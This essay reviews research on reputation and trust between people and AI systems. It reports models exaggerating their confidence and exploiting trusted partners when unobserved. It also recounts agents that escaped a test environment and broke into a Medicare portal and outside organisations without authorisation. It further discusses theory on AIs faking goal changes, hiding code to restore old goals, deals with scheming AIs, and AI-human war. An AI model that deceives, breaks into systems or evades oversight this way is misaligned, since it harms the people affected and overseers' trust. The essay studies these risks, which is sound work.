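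*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests reputation more directly. Five small open models played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma after being told either that future partners would see their choice or that it was anonymous. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when told that partners would see their choice. The other two cooperated only 3.9 points more often. Each trial ended after one round, so a model's choice could not affect its later payoffs, and the models were responding to the description alone.

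A partner's reputation had a larger effect than the model's own. The reasoning models cooperated with high-reputation partners more often than with low-reputation ones, by 53 percentage points, and the other models did so by 37. But when their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest score, +5, than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues see this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out. The difference was small and may not appear in stronger models.

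Some apparent opportunism may be short-sightedness. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues had models play 30 rounds against a scripted partner that was either generous or exploitative. Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, often worked out the best move as if there were only one round. If its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. This calculation leaves out how the partner will respond in later rounds.

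The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners widened from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B. If one sentence can change a model's play this much, its earlier defections are weak evidence of a stable disposition.

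### Overstating confidence to win work

An AI can exploit trust by exaggerating how likely it is to succeed, even if it breaks no promise. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user can do a task herself or pay an AI a smaller fee to try it. The AI knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user pays the fee even if the AI fails, and she can learn how good its work is only by delegating.

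Suppose a task has a 15% chance of success, and the AI would lose all its future work if it failed. If it claims high confidence, it earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing that work. Exaggerating benefits the AI only if the fee is worth more than 85% of everything it could earn later. An AI that expected a long relationship would therefore be honest about this task.

Complete honesty is still not stable in this model, because a user who believed every report would blame any failure on bad luck. Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic AI will therefore not always report honestly when its reports affect what it earns.

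They then gave the AI's role to a language model and told it the true odds, so that it couldn't exaggerate by mistake. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the importance of the current fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Where one failure would have ended the user's trust, it exaggerated about 12 percentage points more often when the current fee outweighed the risk to future work. The risk to its reputation therefore reduced the model's exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

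The model still exaggerated when it had to judge its own chances on real multiple-choice maths questions. It reported an average confidence of 82% when asked directly, and got 73% of the answers right. In the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its reports also became less informative. When it claimed to be at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

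Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took such reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. A user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated could avoid only 29% of that loss, because she still could not tell from a claim of high confidence which tasks it could do. These figures come from a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule, and real people might be more or less cautious.

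The model exaggerated less than a perfectly calculating AI would have. It claimed high confidence on about 72% of the hard tasks in cases where theory predicts that it always would. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that a user would accept a confident report when she was certain to accept it. It also estimated that it would earn less than half a fee from the next task in cases where its reputation would have survived a failure and a full fee was guaranteed. These estimates suggest that it exaggerated less partly because it underestimated how much the user trusted it, so a model that judged this more accurately would probably have exaggerated more.

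## Whose reputation is at stake, and whether either side can bind itself

An eBay seller who cheats a buyer is the one who loses future sales. It is less clear who loses when an AI cheats. A million copies of the same model may be running, its developer may replace it within months, and the developer owns whatever it earns. The prospect of losing a good reputation can restrain an AI only if the loss would affect something the AI cares about.

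### Copies, versions and companies

Suppose one copy of a model can gain 10 units of value for its own task by cheating a customer, and the scandal lowers the value of every copy's work by 0.001 units. With a million copies, the total loss is 1,000. If all the copies share a goal, such as making more paperclips, cheating is a clear mistake. If each copy pursues only its own task, the cheater gains 10 and loses 0.001.

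A model also has less to lose if its developer will soon replace it. If it earns 10 a month from its reputation and will be replaced in six months, it loses at most 60 by grabbing 100. It would still hold back if it cared enough about what its successor could earn. But it couldn't count on the successor to share its goals, since Affonso found that models from the same company can play very differently from one generation to the next. The company's reputation outlasts every model, so the company has the most to lose.

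In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) studies how a group's reputation affects its members. The group's reputation matters because outsiders see each member's conduct only imperfectly. Tirole explains in the 1993 working paper that outsiders could judge each member on its own record if they saw all of its conduct, while no member would have a reason to protect the group's name if they saw none.

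A car buyer doesn't know who built her car, so she can only judge the manufacturer. A careless worker has to worry about the manufacturer, which can see his work and fire him. An AI's developer can similarly retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. But removing only the copy that misbehaved isn't enough, because the other copies are the same model and might do the same in its place.

Tirole also shows how newcomers can inherit a bad reputation. A hospital, for example, might have to choose whether to give an AI agent full or limited access to its records. Full access is worth 10 to the hospital if the agent is honest and −10 if it cheats, while limited access is worth 6 if it is honest and 2 if it cheats. The hospital should therefore give full access only if it is at least 75% sure that the agent will be honest.

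Half of all agents are always honest, 10% always cheat, and 40% are opportunists. The hospital has a 50% chance of finding out about past cheating. If the opportunists have been behaving well, an agent with no known offences is about 95% likely to behave honestly. If they have all been cheating, it is only 67% likely to, so the hospital limits every agent's access, including that of new arrivals. A new opportunist then has little reason to behave well, so the hospital's suspicion remains justified.

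In Tirole's example, a single bad period makes corruption permanent, and a short crackdown doesn't end it. He doesn't claim this always happens, and the result requires that the group's members aren't replaced very quickly. AI models are replaced quickly, so their bad reputation might fade sooner if people see a new version as a fresh start.

### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows who loses trust in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents the government gave to parliament. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a request to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services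 Australia, and took public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

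The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to report the break-in, according to the Associated Press story *'Expressed my disappointment'* in Fortune (2026). So OpenAI lost trust partly because its agent broke in and partly because its staff were slow to report it.

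The breach affected other companies too. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of data centre approvals and of the industry's social licence, meaning the public's willingness to accept it. Tirole's theory would predict this if Australians can't easily tell a careful AI company from a careless one.

In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review but didn't publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that one recommendation was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to set up an AI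 safety regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants "significant penalties".

The European Commission is looking into other incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these cases. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could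 begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

All these penalties would fall on companies. An agent researching medical spending has no future business in Australia to protect, so a bad reputation can restrain it only if its developer responds by training it differently or containing it better. OpenAI has a reason to do this, and in September it announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents.

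But the developer also has to be willing to report what it finds. Australia's security agencies missed the break-in, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI told it. If a company loses 20 by reporting an incident and 100 if someone else exposes it, it does better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. A law that raised the loss from exposure to 400 would lower that threshold to 5%. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, since simply blaming companies that report incidents might teach them to keep quiet.

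### The honest seller's problem

An AI might try to earn trust by promising to behave well once it is powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the *If Anyone Builds It* discussion of promises, consider a case in which both sides badly need such a deal. A reckless developer is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and a younger AI at another lab. That lab could let its AI grow first in return for a promise to look after people.

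Even if the young AI could bind itself, the lab couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so she should buy only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. If half the cars on sale are broken and she can't tell which, she should refuse them all. A seller with a working car then loses the sale because so many of the other cars are broken.

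The buyer can rely on an imperfect test. If half the cars work, and a mechanic approves 95% of working cars and 20% of broken ones, an approved car has an 83% chance of working, which is good enough. Letting an AI become superintelligent would require a much better test. If people would lose 999 times as much from a broken promise as they would gain from a kept one, they would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the AI would keep its word. To get there from even odds, a test that approved 95% of the AIs that would keep their word could approve only about one in a thousand of the others.

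The test also has to predict what a different mind will do. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence might feel the same about its younger self. So even if people looked inside the young AI and found that it sincerely meant to keep its word, they would still have to work out what it was going to become. The AI could offer them tools for this, but they would have no way of knowing whether the tools worked.

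Yudkowsky and Soares think the most realistic AI would be like a car seller who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Such an AI could keep its promises to partners who were able to check them, but people wouldn't be able to.

### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Computer programs can sometimes make checks that people can't. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. The standard conclusion is that both inform.

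In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied programs that play this game after reading each other's code. Its FairBot stays silent if and only if it can prove that the other program will also stay silent. Against a program that always informs, FairBot finds no such proof, so it informs too and gets a three-year sentence instead of four.

Two FairBots will both stay silent, even though each first needs proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots stay silent. If it is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and stay silent, which makes the statement true. The programs can establish this from each other's code, so by the theorem they can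 prove that both stay silent, and both do. This works even if the two programs are in different programming languages.

Like the seller who is honest only with mechanics, a related program called PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but exploits some programs that would cooperate with anyone.

People can't use this method with an AI, because nobody knows how to prove what a large neural network will do by examining the billions of numbers inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has found a theorem that can be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and that would guarantee a good outcome for everyone. Two superintelligences might manage such proofs with each other. They could also build a third AI that they both trusted and gradually hand power over to it. If so, AIs could trust one another without giving people any reason to trust them.

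### An AI that changes what it wants

An AI might instead make itself trustworthy by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give real weight to what they want, then makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change. It therefore no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes strong enough to do so.

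An AI that cares only about paperclips could expect to make more of them by visibly changing its goals. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if people left it running, but there is a 90% chance that they will turn it off, so it expects to make 100. If it visibly changes its goals so that half its effort goes to helping people, they leave it on and it makes 500.

Pretending to change would serve the AI even better than changing if it fooled people more than half the time, since the AI could then expect more than 500 paperclips. Miller and colleagues therefore require that others can see at least part of the AI's goals. The AI must also care how others treat it, and expect to do better by its old goals if it changes them. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change its goals.

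Miller and colleagues point out that an AI's reputation could be less reassuring if the AI can rewrite its goals. An AI that broke a promise could change itself afterwards to win new partners, so it would lose less by breaking its word. But if others knew that an AI could make itself honest and it didn't, it would look dishonest.

Even a sincere change might not last. Before changing, the AI could hide a program that would later restore its old goals, and erase its memory of having done so. In the story, the reformed AI uses a lot of computing power to search for such a program. Its partners would also worry that one exists, which makes the change less valuable.

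The AI might also be less than completely honest. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal weakness and invite an attack. An AI that everyone knows can lie leaves the attacker unsure, and may lose only the surrounding fields.

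Like the used-car deal, this proposal depends on people being able to read an AI's goals. An AI might also have as much trouble reliably changing its goals as developers have today. But if an AI found a way to make its goals readable, people could use that method on other AIs too.

### A promise that growing power undoes

People may have good reason to attack an AI that they can't trust to keep a promise. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why countries sometimes fight even though both would be better off with a deal. One of his reasons is that a country whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this argument to AI.

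Suppose people and an AI have 100 units of resources to share in each of two rounds. A war in the first round would destroy 20% of the resources from both rounds and give the winner the rest. People have a 70% chance of winning today, so they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 200, or 112 units, from fighting now. If they make peace instead, they can count on getting only as much in the second round as they could expect from fighting then.

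| AI's chance of winning in round 2 | What people can count on in round 2 | The most peace could bring them in total | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 140 | 112 |
| 80% | 16 | 116 | 112 |
| 90% | 8 | 108 | 112 |

In the last row, people do better by attacking even if the AI offers them everything in the first round. If the AI also promised them 20 in the second round and kept its promise, people would get 120 and the AI 80, compared with 112 and 48 from war. But once the AI is stronger, it has no reason to give them more than 8.

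Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a country acting before a rival grew stronger. He says bargaining may still work if power shifts gradually, but he expects AI to bring sudden shifts, because new abilities can appear without warning and AIs may improve themselves. He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow for this reason. In his interview with Filan, Salib suggested making AIs' legal rights conditional on their accepting rules that slow AI progress. An AI might agree if it preferred a safe share to a gamble on winning everything.

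Some bargains themselves shift power. If an AI agrees to let people keep an off switch, it becomes weaker and has to trust them not to use the switch unfairly. Here, people may be the ones who can't make a believable promise.

### Promises made to AIs

People haven't always been honest with AI systems. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who offered it $2,000, and some of those users never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such false offers wrong, even though they doubt that ChatGPT is conscious, and they don't think researchers should make them either.

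Safety testing makes the problem worse, because the staged situations that help people discover what an AI would do also teach it that much of what it sees is false. If only one offer in a hundred is real and the AI can't tell which, an offer of 500 is worth 5 to it on average. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that developers could get around this by reserving a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be true and never using it in deceptive tests.

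*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes deals with AIs that want power but are too weak to be confident of taking it. People would pay these AIs to reveal their aims or do useful work. An AI that expects to gain 150 units of value from an attack should accept a promised payment of 200 if it is more than 75% sure of receiving it. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid, people have to offer more than 300.

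In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers that define how they work) for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on the answers. It had already tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic introduced a standard process and published a support page.

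Retirement is less of a threat to a model whose weights are preserved, since someone could run it again. But storing the weights and interviewing the model take little effort, so keeping promises to do these things is only weak evidence of how people would treat an AI when they had much more to gain by breaking their word.
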